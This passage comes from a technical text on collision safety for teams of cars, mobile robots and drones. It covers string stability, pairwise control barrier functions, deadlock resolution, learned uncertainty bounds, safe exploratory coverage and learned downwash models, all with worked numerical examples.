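The condition for string stability does not contain η, the gap at standstill, so lengthening every gap by the same amount does not damp waves. Suppose ten cars use the ACC from the worked example, with a standstill gap of 60 metres. At 15 metres per second they drive about 82 metres apart. If the first car's speed swings by 1 metre per second every 21 seconds, the tenth car's speed swings by 2.8 metres per second. Yet every gap stays within 6 metres of its average, far from both 0 and 200 metres, so a shield like the one in the ten-car simulation would make no corrections.

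Conversely, if η is zero, a line can meet the condition for string stability and still come to rest bumper to bumper. The condition also applies only to disturbances small enough for the brakes to provide the braking that the equation requires, so it doesn't guarantee safety in an emergency stop.

Avoiding crashes and damping waves therefore need separate requirements, but one controller can meet both. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a stricter property, overdamped string stability, in which disturbances die away without overshoot and cars following one another are guaranteed not to collide. For the ACC equation above, their conditions reduce to *k*<sub>2</sub>*t* ≥ 1. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, *k*<sub>2</sub> would have to be at least 0.67, about twice the highest value fitted to any of the seven 2018 cars. *Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons*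 (2023) presents a controller that was designed for safety but also damped a wave in a line of four vehicles. The lead vehicle's speed swing of 0.2 metres per second shrank to 0.107, 0.061 and 0.037 in the three behind it. This is encouraging, but a single wave is a weak test because an unstable car can damp some waves and amplify others.

For cars that learn, training has to include the damping requirement in some form. The driving cost in the ten-car simulation counts only the gaps, so it doesn't reward an agent for being easy to follow. Designers could add a penalty for changing speed, and learned controllers have reduced stop-and-go waves on a Tennessee freeway. But a penalty only encourages damping. To guarantee it, each car's speed must never swing more than the speed of the car in front, for waves of any length. If every car met this condition, no wave could grow along the line. A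 shield that checks only the present gap and speeds cannot enforce the condition, because the size of a swing becomes apparent only over many seconds.

Regulators have begun to treat string stability as a separate requirement. United Nations Regulation No 171 sets the rules for approving driver-assistance systems that need human supervision. It entered into force on 22 September 2024 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). A later series of amendments, listed as adopted in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), adds provisions on maintaining string stability.

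## Mobile robots that must avoid one another

In a line of cars, each car has one neighbour in front and one behind, so designers can order the promises from the back of the line to the front. Robots on an open floor can meet from any side and in any number, so their promises have no natural order. Designers need another way to decide how much each robot brakes when two meet. They usually use a barrier function, a formula for how close two robots are to the point where they can no longer avoid a collision. A small robot can evaluate it many times a second, and it works with any policy, including one that is still learning.

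### The gap that two robots need

Suppose two robots approach each other head-on at 2 metres per second each, and each can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Each needs 2 metres to stop, so they must start braking when they are at least 4 metres apart. If each robot's filter treats the other robot as a fixed obstacle, as the filters in the hospital corridor do, both start braking at a gap of 2 metres and collide at 1.4 metres per second each.

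Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, replace the stopping distance of one robot with a condition on the pair. Let Δ*p* be the position of robot *i* minus that of robot *j*, Δ*v* the difference of their velocities, and *D*<sub>s</sub> the smallest distance allowed between them. The closing speed is the rate at which the distance between them shrinks:

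$$c=-\frac{\Delta p\cdot\Delta v}{\|\Delta p\|}.$$

Motion at right angles to the line between the robots does not count, because it only carries them around each other. If both brake as hard as they can, at rates α<sub>i</sub> and α<sub>j</sub>, the closing speed falls by α<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>j</sub> every second. The robots come closer by *c*²/(2(α<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>j</sub>)) before it reaches zero, and they are safe if this leaves them at least *D*<sub>s</sub> apart. Solving that condition for *c* gives the pairwise barrier function

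$$h=\sqrt{2(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)(\|\Delta p\|-D_s)}\;-\;c.$$

The first term is the highest closing speed from which the pair can still stop in time, so *h* is that speed minus their actual closing speed. In the example, the closing speed is 4 metres per second and the joint braking rate is 2 metres per second squared. If the gap means the distance beyond *D*<sub>s</sub>, then *h* is zero at a gap of 4 metres and negative at any smaller gap.

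### How the filter uses the formula

A filter that waited until *h* reached zero would have to slam on the brakes. Wang and colleagues instead limit how fast *h* may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\;\ge\;-\kappa h^3,$$

where κ is a positive number that the designers choose. While *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero the permitted rate shrinks to nothing, so *h* can never become negative. Any function that is non-negative on a chosen set of states can serve as a barrier function if some available action meets a condition of this kind at every state in the set. Engineers then do not have to compute the whole safe set. They have to find a suitable formula instead, and here the stopping distance supplies one.

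For two robots on a head-on course, working out the derivative turns the condition into a minimum for their joint braking rate:

$$\text{joint braking}\;\ge\;\frac{(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)\,c}{\sqrt{2(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)(\|\Delta p\|-D_s)}}-\kappa h^3.$$

With κ = 1 and the closing speed of 4 metres per second, *h* is 2 at a gap of 9 metres and the right-hand side is negative, so the filter does nothing. At 6.25 metres, *h* has fallen to 1 and the robots must brake at a joint rate of at least 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. If they were still closing at 4 metres per second at a gap of 4 metres, they would have to brake at the full joint rate of 2. With a smaller κ, the filter acts sooner and more gently. At κ = 1/6, it would already be acting at 9 metres.

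In two dimensions the formula is longer, but it remains linear in the two accelerations *u<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>j</sub>*. It has the form −Δ*p* · (*u<sub>i</sub>* − *u<sub>j</sub>*) ≤ *b<sub>ij</sub>*, where *b<sub>ij</sub>* depends only on the present positions and velocities. This makes it easy to split between the robots. Wang and colleagues give each robot a share in proportion to its acceleration limit:

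$$-\Delta p\cdot u_i\le\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j}\,b_{ij},\qquad \Delta p\cdot u_j\le\frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j}\,b_{ij}.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives back the condition on the pair, so if each robot keeps to its own share, the pair is safe without exchanging messages. If one robot could brake at 3 metres per second squared and the other at only 1, an equal split would require 2 from each when the pair needed its full combined braking, which is more than the weaker robot can manage. With proportional shares, both robots reach their limits at the same moment.

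Each robot then solves a small optimisation at every step. It looks for the acceleration closest to the one its policy proposed, *û<sub>i</sub>*, that respects its share for every nearby robot:

$$\min_{u_i}\ \|u_i-\hat u_i\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\Delta p_{ij}\cdot u_i\le\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j}b_{ij}\ \text{ for every neighbour } j,$$

along with the robot's own acceleration limit. There are only two unknowns, the acceleration in each direction, and one inequality per neighbour. Robots beyond a certain distance drop out because nothing they do in the next moment could break the condition. On a laptop, the calculation took 6 milliseconds per step with 20 robots and 8 milliseconds with 100. A central computer that solved the problem for all the robots at once took 12 and 238 milliseconds.

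The central version still has an advantage. In a simulation where 20 robots on a circle all had to reach the opposite side, the robots with separate filters slowed down much more near one another and took longer to finish, because they could not count on coordination and had to start avoiding each other earlier.

### When the constraints conflict

When a robot has several neighbours, there may be no acceleration that satisfies all the inequalities. The condition above ensures only that two robots can stop approaching each other, so they might still be moving together towards a third. Wang and colleagues therefore derive a stricter barrier function, under which any two robots can brake to a standstill without coming too close. If the optimisation has no solution, the robot brakes fully and waits until there is one. In a simulated encounter between two robots, the stricter filter overrode the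 robots' own controllers for 5.4 seconds in total, compared with 4.5 seconds for the basic one. A third version, which lets *h* fall faster but penalises this, overrode them for only 2.9 seconds but cannot guarantee a solution.

The team also tested the basic filter on eight small wheeled robots that had to swap places in a confined space, with controllers designed to drive them into one another. All eight swapped places in about 15 seconds without colliding. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory where outsiders run their own programs on real robots over the internet. The laboratory uses the same type of filter to change users' commands only when a collision is imminent. A user's program is a reasonable substitute for a policy early in training because nobody can predict what either will do. The filter's inequalities don't depend on the policy, so the guarantee still holds after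 every update, as a shield's does.

It depends on the other robot braking too. For a body that keeps its velocity instead of reacting, Wang and colleagues give a version in which only the first robot brakes, so α<sub>i</sub> replaces α<sub>i</sub> + α<sub>j</sub>. The table shows how this changes the example when the first robot drives at 2 metres per second.

| Assumption about the other robot | Gap needed |
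|---|---|
| It stands still | 2 m |
| It approaches at 2 m/s and brakes equally hard | 4 m |
| It approaches at 2 m/s and does not brake | 8 m |

In the last case the first robot has to stop and then back away at 2 metres per second. Suppose its filter is designed for shared braking, but the other robot never brakes. If the first robot waited until *h* reached zero, it would start full braking at a gap of 4 metres, and the two would collide at a closing speed of 2.8 metres per second. With κ = 1 the filter starts braking gently at a gap of just under 7 metres. This makes the collision less severe but cannot prevent it, because the first robot needs 8 metres even with full braking. No gap would be enough if the other robot could speed up without limit.

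### Safe but stuck

Suppose two robots and their goals lie on one straight line, with each robot's goal behind the other robot. The robots approach, slow down and stop in deadlock, even if there is plenty of open floor on either side.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, prove that this always happens from such a starting position, whatever the robots' speeds and however far away their goals are. They use simplified robots that set their velocity directly, and the barrier function *h* = ‖Δ*p*‖² − *D*<sub>s</sub>². At first both robots drive straight towards their goals. Then one robot's constraint takes effect, and a little later the other's. From that moment on, both robots use up exactly the approach that the barrier allows, which gives

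$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-\kappa h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h(t)=h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}.$$

If the safety distance is 1 metre, κ = 1 and the robots start this phase 2 metres apart, then after five seconds they are 1.01 metres apart and have practically stopped. Neither moves sideways, because each robot's desired velocity and the permitted velocity closest to it both point along the line joining the robots. Making one robot more aggressive than the other changes only the time at which each constraint takes effect.

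In a mechanical interpretation of the optimisation, a robot in deadlock behaves as if a spring pulled it towards its goal while every other robot at exactly the safety distance pushed it away, and the forces cancel. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, had already found the same balance for robots with limited acceleration and the barrier function of Wang and colleagues. The number of patterns in which robots can block one another rises steeply with the size of the group, from one pattern for two robots to four for three robots and 18 for four robots.

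How often deadlock occurs in practice depends on the number of robots. Two real wheeled robots deadlocked only when perfectly aligned, and sensor noise made that alignment so hard to achieve that the team had to place the robots in deadlock deliberately. Three robots that started at the corners of a triangle and headed for the opposite sides deadlocked on their own in the laboratory.

A random nudge can free deadlocked robots, but they may return straight to the deadlock or be nudged into each other's way again. Wang and colleagues use a consistent nudge instead. When a robot detects that it is standing still although its policy commands it to move, the software shifts the commanded direction slightly to the left. If the robot is stuck between two neighbours, the software loosens the constraint on the left and tightens the one on the right. Because every robot follows the same rule, they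 circle one another clockwise. The method cannot help a robot that has no permitted movement, and it cannot rule out livelock, in which robots keep moving without making progress.

Grover and colleagues (2022) give a proof for a more elaborate procedure. Once the software detects a deadlock, the robots rotate around their common centre, staying exactly the safety distance apart, until they have swapped places. Each then drives straight to its goal. They are now moving apart, so the deadlock cannot return. The proof covers two robots and extends to three, and it assumes enough open floor for the rotation. In a corridor too narrow for this, one robot would have to back out.

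For robots that learn, sharing a convention for passing matters more than how clever the convention is. If two robots meet head-on and each has learned to step to its own left, they pass. If one has learned to step left and the other right, they move to the same side and block each other again. Robots trained separately may well learn different habits, and a safety filter does not prevent this. Garg and colleagues list combined guarantees of safety and liveness (the property that a robot eventually gets where it is going) among the field's open problems.

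### Dividing the duty unequally

To split the constraint by acceleration limits, each robot must know its neighbours' limits. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) compares three ways to divide the constraint in mixed teams. Two of them need the neighbour's acceleration limit. The third suits a robot that has to estimate that limit from the way the neighbour moves. The dangerous error is to overestimate it. If the robots in the head-on example could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, but one of them estimated the other's limit at 3, it would calculate that a gap of 2 metres was enough when 4 were necessary.

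People pose a harder problem, because their share depends on custom as well as on their brakes. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, try to measure it. They define an agent's responsibility as its willingness to deviate from what it wanted to do in order to keep an encounter safe. In their model the agents act as if they jointly solved

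$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_N}\ \sum_i w_i\,\|u_i-\hat u_i\|^2\quad\text{subject to the barrier condition},$$

where the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. (The full version has two further terms, which keep the solution unique and permit violations at a high price.) A weight of 0 means full responsibility, because deviating then costs that agent nothing.

For example, two agents may have to produce a joint braking rate *B*. If their weights sum to 1, minimising *w*₁*b*₁² + *w*₂*b*₂² with *b*₁ + *b*₂ = *B* gives *b*₁ = *w*₂*B* and *b*₂ = *w*₁*B*. If the first agent's weight is 0.2, it does 80% of the braking.

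To find the weights from recordings, the software starts with a guess, solves the optimisation for every recorded moment, and compares the result with what the agents did. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. A small neural network can make the weights depend on the situation, such as which agent is ahead and which is faster. On artificial data with known weights, the method recovered them from 128 noisy examples.

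Remy and colleagues then applied it to pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance, with no rule about who went first. In recordings where a faster car came from behind and overtook, the method assigned most of the responsibility to the slower car, which matched what the drivers did. The results were much less useful when both cars started side by side at the same speed. One driver went first in some of these encounters and the other driver did in others, and the method split responsibility equally in every situation.

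An equal split is a fair average across these encounters, but it may not match any individual one. If a robot relies on the other driver for half the braking and that driver does none, the robot has planned for the second row of the table above when the third row applies. Remy and colleagues propose a probabilistic version as the next step, which could distinguish between the two kinds of driver.

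The method also requires each driver's desired behaviour, which recordings do not contain, so the team specified it by hand. In their formula, a driver who is ahead usually wants to speed up, and one who is behind wants to keep the same speed. A driver who is ahead but never wanted to go faster will therefore appear to have made a concession. The weights are useful for describing encounters, but a robot that braked less because of them would be relying on a guess about other people's intentions.

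### Learning bounds on how others move

A robot can also learn how wrong its predictions of other agents tend to be, without settling whose duty it is to avoid a collision. In *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot that had to cross an area with 3 to 12 other agents. About half of these drove blindly to their own goals, and the others avoided collisions to varying degrees. The robot had no information about which were which.

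The barrier function counts only the robot's own ability to accelerate. It also does not account for the drop in closing speed as the robot brakes, so it requires twice the gap given by the formula for a body that does not react. The remaining danger is that another agent does not go where the model predicts.

The prediction errors come from a statistical model, a Gaussian process, which supplies a likely range as well as a best estimate. The method has two stages:

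1. Before the robot sets out, the team simulates agents moving and interacting, and fits the model's main parameters to these data. They determine how erratic the agents are and which errors tend to occur together.
2. While the robot drives, the software compares each agent's recent movements with the predictions. It then calculates a range that should contain the next error with probability 1 − δ, and encloses that range in a box.

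The filter accepts an action only if the barrier condition holds for every error in the box. The box contains infinitely many errors, but a standard mathematical transformation reduces the problem to another small optimisation that the robot can solve in real time.

With δ set to 0.05, the team ran 1,000 random trials and repeated them with an ordinary barrier filter that had no learned bounds. The ordinary filter led to collisions in 15.0% of trials and the new one in 1.5%. This improvement involved little tradeoff, because the average distance the robot kept in collision-free trials was almost the same (7.4 against 7.3). About 97% of the true errors fell within two standard deviations of the prediction.

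The theorem behind the method guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ, but this probability applies to the error at a single step, so a failure could still be likely over a whole trip. The trials went far better than the guarantee implies because most errors outside the box do no harm. The 98.5% success rate is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not explain. That rate is also far too low for a hospital, where a robot making 50 trips a day would hit something on most days. The test was severe, though, because half the crowd ignored the robot.

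### Data about the old policy

Cheng and colleagues fitted the model's parameters to simulated interactions before giving the robot its new filter, which creates a problem they do not discuss. The agents that avoid collisions respond to what the robot does, so the data show how they reacted to the old policy, and they will react differently to the new one. The agents that ignore everyone behave the same under both policies.

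For example, suppose people in a corridor stray up to 0.3 metres from their predicted path when a robot leaves them no extra room. If the robot leaves a margin of *m* metres, they use half of it and stray up to 0.3 + 0.5*m* metres. The engineers record people around the old robot, which left no margin, and set the new margin to 0.3 metres. People now stray up to 0.45 metres. The engineers record again and set the margin to 0.45 metres, and people stray up to 0.525 metres. With repeated updates, the margin approaches 0.6 metres, at which people would stray no further than the margin. Each updated margin is too small, even though it exactly fits the data used to set it.

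If people used up the whole margin instead of half, there would be no such end point. Each update would add another 0.3 metres, until the robot left so much room that it could no longer move. People may also stop yielding once they learn that a robot always does, and earlier data will then overstate how often they yield.

The second stage of the method only partly helps. Recent observations shift the best estimate, but the width of the range does not depend on the errors the robot has just observed. Cheng and colleagues point out that the parameters fitted beforehand determine much of this width. If an agent starts behaving unexpectedly, the centre of the box moves but the box does not widen.

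More data of the same kind would not help, since all of it would describe reactions to the old policy. Engineers can instead change the policy in small steps and record new data after each one, using an additional margin in the meantime. They can also track how many prediction errors fall outside the range. If 3% did before an update and 10% do afterwards, the model is out of date. Alternatively, they can use a bound that no reaction can break, such as the top speed of the other robots or a person's fastest walk, but this is the worst-case filter again, with which the robot never leaves its charging bay.

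### Barrier functions learned by neural networks

The pairwise barrier function comes from a simple fact about braking. For a legged robot on a stairway or a dozen drones carrying one load, nobody has a formula of that kind. Researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as *h*, often together with the policy that is supposed to keep it non-negative. The training penalises violations of three requirements at a large number of sampled states:

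$$\sum_{\text{safe states}}\max(0,\varepsilon-h)+\sum_{\text{failure states}}\max(0,\varepsilon+h)+\sum_{\text{samples with }h\ge0}\max\big(0,\varepsilon-\dot h-\kappa h\big).$$

The first sum makes *h* positive at states the designers want to permit, the second makes it negative at failures, and the third keeps it from falling too quickly. The small margin ε makes these requirements slightly stricter than necessary. When the total reaches zero, the network meets all of them at every sample.

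That proves nothing about the states in between. In their comparison of methods for teams of robots, Garg and colleagues judge that learned certificates, which include these barrier functions, guarantee safety in theory but not in practice, while hand-designed filters guarantee it in both. Learned certificates have the advantage of needing no expertise in the particular system, although they do need a model of how the robots move.

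A small error at the edge of the safe set can have noticeable consequences. Suppose the network gives the head-on pair a slightly positive value at a gap of 4 metres and a closing speed of 4.2 metres per second, when the true limit is 4 metres per second, an error of 5%. Even if both robots brake fully, they will still be closing at 1.3 metres per second when the gap is used up. Adding 0.41 metres to the safety distance would compensate for this error, but engineers can only choose that margin if they know how large the network's errors can be.

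Turning samples into a proof requires a limit on how fast the tested quantity can change between states. If the third requirement holds with a margin of 0.1 at a sample, and the quantity can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the requirement also holds everywhere within 0.05 of that sample. For two robots, four numbers describe the relevant state: their differences in position and velocity. Covering position differences of up to 5 metres and velocity differences of up to 4 metres per second in each direction takes about a billion samples, which a computer can handle. Three robots have eight such numbers and would need more than 10<sup>19</sup> samples. Verification software uses better methods than a plain grid, but Garg and colleagues still list high dimensions, changing sets of neighbours and delayed messages as main obstacles.

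This favours learning a barrier function for one pair of robots, checking it thoroughly and using it for every pair in the group, just as Wang and colleagues use their formula for every pair. However, checking each pair does not show that a robot with five neighbours can satisfy all five conditions at once, so the robots still need something like Wang and colleagues' emergency braking.

Without such a check, learned safety values (networks that serve the same purpose as *h*) allowed some violations in both the 2025 car tests of Oh and colleagues and the 2026 robot contests of Wu and colleagues. The car had no violations when its filter simulated a safe stop before allowing an action. This suggests that the network could be used to propose a way to stay safe, with a separate calculation to confirm that it exists. When other agents are present, that calculation again depends on an assumption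 about what they will do.

A complete check would prove as much about a learned barrier function as about a hand-written one, but the guarantee depends on which property the engineers checked. If they showed that there is always an available action that keeps *h* from falling too fast, a filter can enforce that action while the policy keeps learning. If they trained the network together with a policy and showed only that this policy's actions meet the condition, the proof no longer applies after the policy's next update. And if they trained and checked the network in a team where every robot runs that same policy, the proof doesn't cover encounters with people or with robots still running an older version.

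## Drones exploring an area with unknown hazards

Designers can write a barrier function only if they know in advance what counts as dangerous, such as two robots less than a metre apart. Drones surveying a forest may lack that knowledge. A valley may hold a storm that a drone can detect only by flying close enough to take a reading. *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) presents SafeMaC, an algorithm that lets several drones find good observation posts in such an area without entering dangerous places.

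The main example is a survey of gorilla nests. Each drone observes a small disc around its position, and the team looks for positions whose discs together cover as many nests as possible. The drones start with no map of the nests or the dangerous weather, but they can measure both, with some noise, at the places they visit.

### From one reading to a range

Let *q*(*v*) be a safety score for place *v*, which is negative where flying is dangerous. The drones estimate it with a Gaussian process, as the robot in the last section did with its prediction errors. Here the model covers every place, including places nobody has visited. It assumes that scores at nearby places are similar. Suppose that before any reading the estimate is 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. A drone then reads the value *y* at place *z*. For a place *v* whose score has correlation *k* with the score at *z*,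 the new estimate μ and standard deviation σ are

$$\mu(v)=\frac{k\,y}{1+s^2},\qquad \sigma^2(v)=1-\frac{k^2}{1+s^2},$$

where *s*² is the variance of the measurement noise. The confidence bounds are *l* = μ − βσ and *u* = μ + βσ, and a larger β makes them more cautious.

The simulations used β = 3 and, in the artificial test areas, a noise variance of 0.001. With these values, a reading of 0.7 gives lower and upper bounds of about 0.6 and 0.8 at *z*. At a place whose correlation with *z* is 0.8, the bounds are −1.2 and 2.4, so the drone can't rule out danger there.

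After every reading, the software recalculates the bounds, but it keeps the old lower bound if that was higher and the old upper bound if that was lower. The range for a place therefore never gets wider.

### A cautious and a hopeful estimate

To certify places that no drone has visited, the algorithm also needs a limit *L* on how much the score can change per metre. Suppose *L* is 0.2. If the score at *z* is at least 0.6, it can't fall below zero within 0.6/0.2 = 3 metres. A place *v* joins the cautious estimate of the safe area if some place *z* already in that estimate satisfies

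$$l(z)-L\,d(v,z)\ge 0,$$

where *d* is the distance between them. The drone must also be able to reach *v* and return without leaving the cautious estimate. Drones fly only inside this area.

The hopeful estimate uses the upper bound and a small margin ε:

$$u(z)-\varepsilon-L\,d(v,z)\ge 0.$$

With an upper bound of 0.8 and a margin of 0.1, the rule reaches (0.8 − 0.1)/0.2 = 3.5 metres from *z*. Drones may not yet enter places between 3 and 3.5 metres away, but more readings at *z* might still certify them. Places further out can also stay under consideration, because the software applies the rule again from each place that might still be certified.

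The margin prevents a drone from measuring forever to determine whether a barely safe place is safe. After about four readings that average 0.7, the bounds at *z* are close to 0.65 and 0.75. Both estimates then reach about 3.25 metres, so a fifth reading at *z* would be pointless.

To go further, a drone flies towards the edge of the certified area and measures there. If the lower bound at the edge is again 0.6, the drone gains another 3 metres. If it is 0.1, the drone gains only half a metre. Exploration therefore slows down as the drones approach a hazard.

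### One round of the algorithm

The hopeful estimate determines where exploring is worthwhile, and the cautious estimate determines where the drones may fly. Each round combines the two:

1. The software places the drones' discs one after another, leaving out places it has already ruled out as unsafe. The first disc goes where the upper bounds on nest density add up to the most. Each later disc counts only places that no earlier disc covers.
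2. Each drone receives a goal inside its own disc. At first this is the place where the nest density is most uncertain. Once the densities are known well enough, the goal is a place that is hopeful but not yet certified.
3. If a drone's goal is not certified, the drone takes a hazard reading at a certified place from which it might extend the safe area towards the goal.
4. If every goal is certified, the drones fly there and measure the nest density.
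5. If the readings have changed the area that the drones might safely reach, the software places the discs again.

The search ends when every place under the discs is settled and little uncertainty about the nests remains.

Suppose disc A covers ten nests, disc B covers nine, six of which are also in A, and disc C covers five others. The first drone takes A. The second takes C, which adds five nests, because B would add only three. This one-at-a-time method is not always optimal, but for coverage problems like this it achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of drones, whereas a central shield for the grid worlds grows exponentially. The Gaussian process is a more serious limit, because doubling the number of readings makes processing take about eight times as long.

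Some drones may be unable to reach one another's areas safely, for example if a storm front lies between them. The software then divides the team into groups, and each group covers its own area.

All the drones' readings feed the same model, so one drone can certify places for another. The benefit depends on where they measure. If three drones all take a reading of 0.7 at the same place, the lower bound rises only from 0.60 to about 0.65, and the certified area grows from 28 to 33 square metres. If they take those readings at three safe places far apart, they certify 85 square metres. The paper's proof doesn't reflect this benefit, because its worst-case limit on the number of rounds does not fall when drones join the team.

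### What the guarantee requires

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no drone ever visits a place with a negative score. This is much stronger than the per-step guarantee for the robot in a crowd, because the probability covers every drone and the whole search. They also prove that the search ends after a limited number of rounds, with at least 63% of the best coverage the drones could safely achieve, minus a small chosen tolerance.

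Each drone must start at a place known to be safe. The score must not change over time and must be as smooth as the designers assumed. The drones' movements must be known and free of randomness, so the theorem does not cover a gust that carries a drone one square too far. All drones must complete their measurements before any starts the next round, so one broken radio could delay the whole team.

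The smoothness assumption is easier to justify for some hazards than for others. The distance to the nearest wall can't change faster than the drone moves, so engineers can calculate *L* for a score based on distance. Weather has no such limit, and if the score near a storm could fall by 0.3 per metre instead of 0.2, a lower bound of 0.6 would guarantee safety for only 2 metres, and the outermost metre of the certified disc might be dangerous. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees do not apply where the hazard is less regular than assumed.

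### Gorillas, obstacles and artificial maps

The team tested SafeMaC in simulation, mostly with three drones on a 30 × 30 grid. One set of maps was artificial, and another contained block-shaped obstacles. The third used real nest counts from the Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary in Cameroon, with cloud cover representing dangerous weather. The results are averages over 50 runs for each type of map.

The first comparison method explored the entire safe area before looking for good posts. SafeMaC reached similar coverage and was up to 50% more sample-efficient, because it didn't investigate places that weren't needed for good posts. The second method looked for posts only inside the cautious estimate and measured the hazard only incidentally. It finished quickly but chose much poorer posts. The pattern was the same with up to 15 drones and boards of up to 60 × 60 squares.

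Even on a day when the whole sanctuary was safe, measuring the nest density at the most uncertain place in each disc increased coverage by up to 25% compared with measuring at the centre.

These results are good evidence that the method needs fewer measurements, but weaker evidence that it is safe. The proof requires a value of β that depends on the noise, the smoothness of the score and the number of readings, but the simulations used 3 because that had worked in practice. The weather also stayed constant during each run, and the drones moved from square to square without drifting.

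### When the hazard is another drone

SafeMaC has no rule that keeps the drones apart. It gives them different goals, but their routes can cross, and the paper leaves the flying to a separate controller. Engineers could add a filter based on a barrier function to prevent collisions. However, without access to the hazard map, the filter might make a drone swerve out of the certified area. If the filter kept the drone inside that area, it might find no way past an oncoming drone.

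Treating the other drone as part of the unknown hazard would not work either, because the software keeps the highest lower bound it has ever calculated for each place, which is safe only if the hazard never changes. Suppose a drone reads 0.7 at a place while its neighbour is far away, and the software certifies the place at 0.6. If the neighbour then hovers directly above that place, a new reading might be −0.3, but the place would stay certified at 0.6.

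A drone can endanger another without touching it, because its rotors push air down onto any drone below. The Crazyflie, the palm-sized drone from the safety filter tests, weighs 34 grams, and operators usually keep two of them at least 60 centimetres apart vertically. Shi, Hönig and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural-Swarm* that when two hover 30 centimetres apart, this downwash pushes the lower one down with a force equal to the weight of 9 grams. With standard motors and a full battery, the drone can lift about 48 grams including its own weight, which leaves about 14 grams of spare lift. If the downwash from several drones exceeds that, the lowest drone sinks whatever its policy does. Strong downwash also prevents a drone from braking at its full rate, which the barrier functions in the last section assume is always possible.

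### Learning the force of the air

Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict this force so that the controller could counteract it. During test flights, they calculated the thrust from the motor commands and measured the acceleration. The part of the acceleration that thrust and gravity did not explain had to come from the neighbours' air. The network has the form

$$\hat f_i=\rho\Big(\sum_{j}\phi(x_{ij})\Big),$$

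where *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the position and velocity of neighbour *j* relative to drone *i*. One network, φ, turns each neighbour's data into a list of numbers. The software adds up these lists, and a second network, ρ, turns the sum into a vertical force. The order of the neighbours makes no difference, and the same networks work for any number of them. Because ρ comes after the addition, the predicted force can differ from the sum of the separate forces, as the real force does.

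Collecting the data was risky because it required flying drones close together, where an uncorrected drone is pushed off course. The team began with two drones and no model, trained a first network, and used it to fly the pair closer together. They then repeated this with more drones. The procedure resembles SafeMaC's expansion from a safe start, but without a bound guaranteeing that each next step was safe.

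In the main test, drones at different heights swapped sides and were all briefly stacked vertically, 20 to 25 centimetres apart. The team fitted stronger motors for these flights. The table shows the largest height error of any drone over six repetitions.

| Controller | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned force | 9.4 cm | 13.9 cm | 20.9 cm | 31.4 cm |
| Trained on 2 drones | 2.7 cm | 15.0 cm | 29.4 cm | – |
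| Trained on up to 3 drones | 2.6 cm | 8.2 cm | 14.0 cm | 15.9 cm |
| Trained on up to 4 drones | 2.4 cm | 6.1 cm | 10.2 cm | 15.0 cm |

The network trained only on pairs did well with two drones, but with three or four it did worse than using no network. Its training data contained no examples of several downwashes combining. Engineers therefore can't reuse a model of one pair for every pair in a group, the way they can reuse a barrier function.

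According to the theorem behind the controller, each drone's position error shrinks to within a limit proportional to the fastest rate at which the network's prediction error can change. The paper assumes that this rate is bounded. It also reports that the motors sometimes reached full power in the tests with three or more drones, and no controller can then cancel the force completely. Drones can collide even when their errors stay within the limit. For example, if two neighbours are meant to fly 25 centimetres apart and each may be off by 15, their combined error can exceed the gap.

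Still, learning this force has an advantage over learning how people react to a robot. The force depends on where the neighbours are and how they move, not on the policy that brought them there. Flight data therefore stay valid after a neighbour's software update, as long as the new policy keeps the drones in arrangements the data cover.

Later that year, *Neural-Swarm2* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to drones of two sizes. When a large drone passed over a small one, accounting for the learned force reduced the small drone's median height error from 17 to 7 centimetres. The team also flew 16 drones with vertical gaps as small as 24 centimetres. Some of these drones had up to 15 neighbours, whereas the training data contained at most two per drone. Predictions became less accurate, and the largest error of one small drone fell only from 15 to 10 centimetres.

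A controller can't cancel a force beyond the strength of the drone's motors, so the team also built a planner that chooses routes to limit these forces. In one simulated swap, a planner without the learned model sent the large drone over two small ones, and the force on them exceeded their limit of 5 grams. The new planner sent the small drones over the large one.

Newer methods need less data and adapt faster. Hsieh, Chee and Hsieh (2025), in *Online Adaptation for Flying Quadrotors in Tight Formations*, combined a learned model with corrections during flight to keep three drones stacked closely above one another. Hsieh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight*, needed less than 30 seconds of training data. Their controller reduced the average tracking error by 31% and recalculated its commands every 5 milliseconds.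 That makes tight formations practical for small onboard computers, but reducing the average error does not guarantee a limit on the largest error.

### Continuous motion and hazards that change

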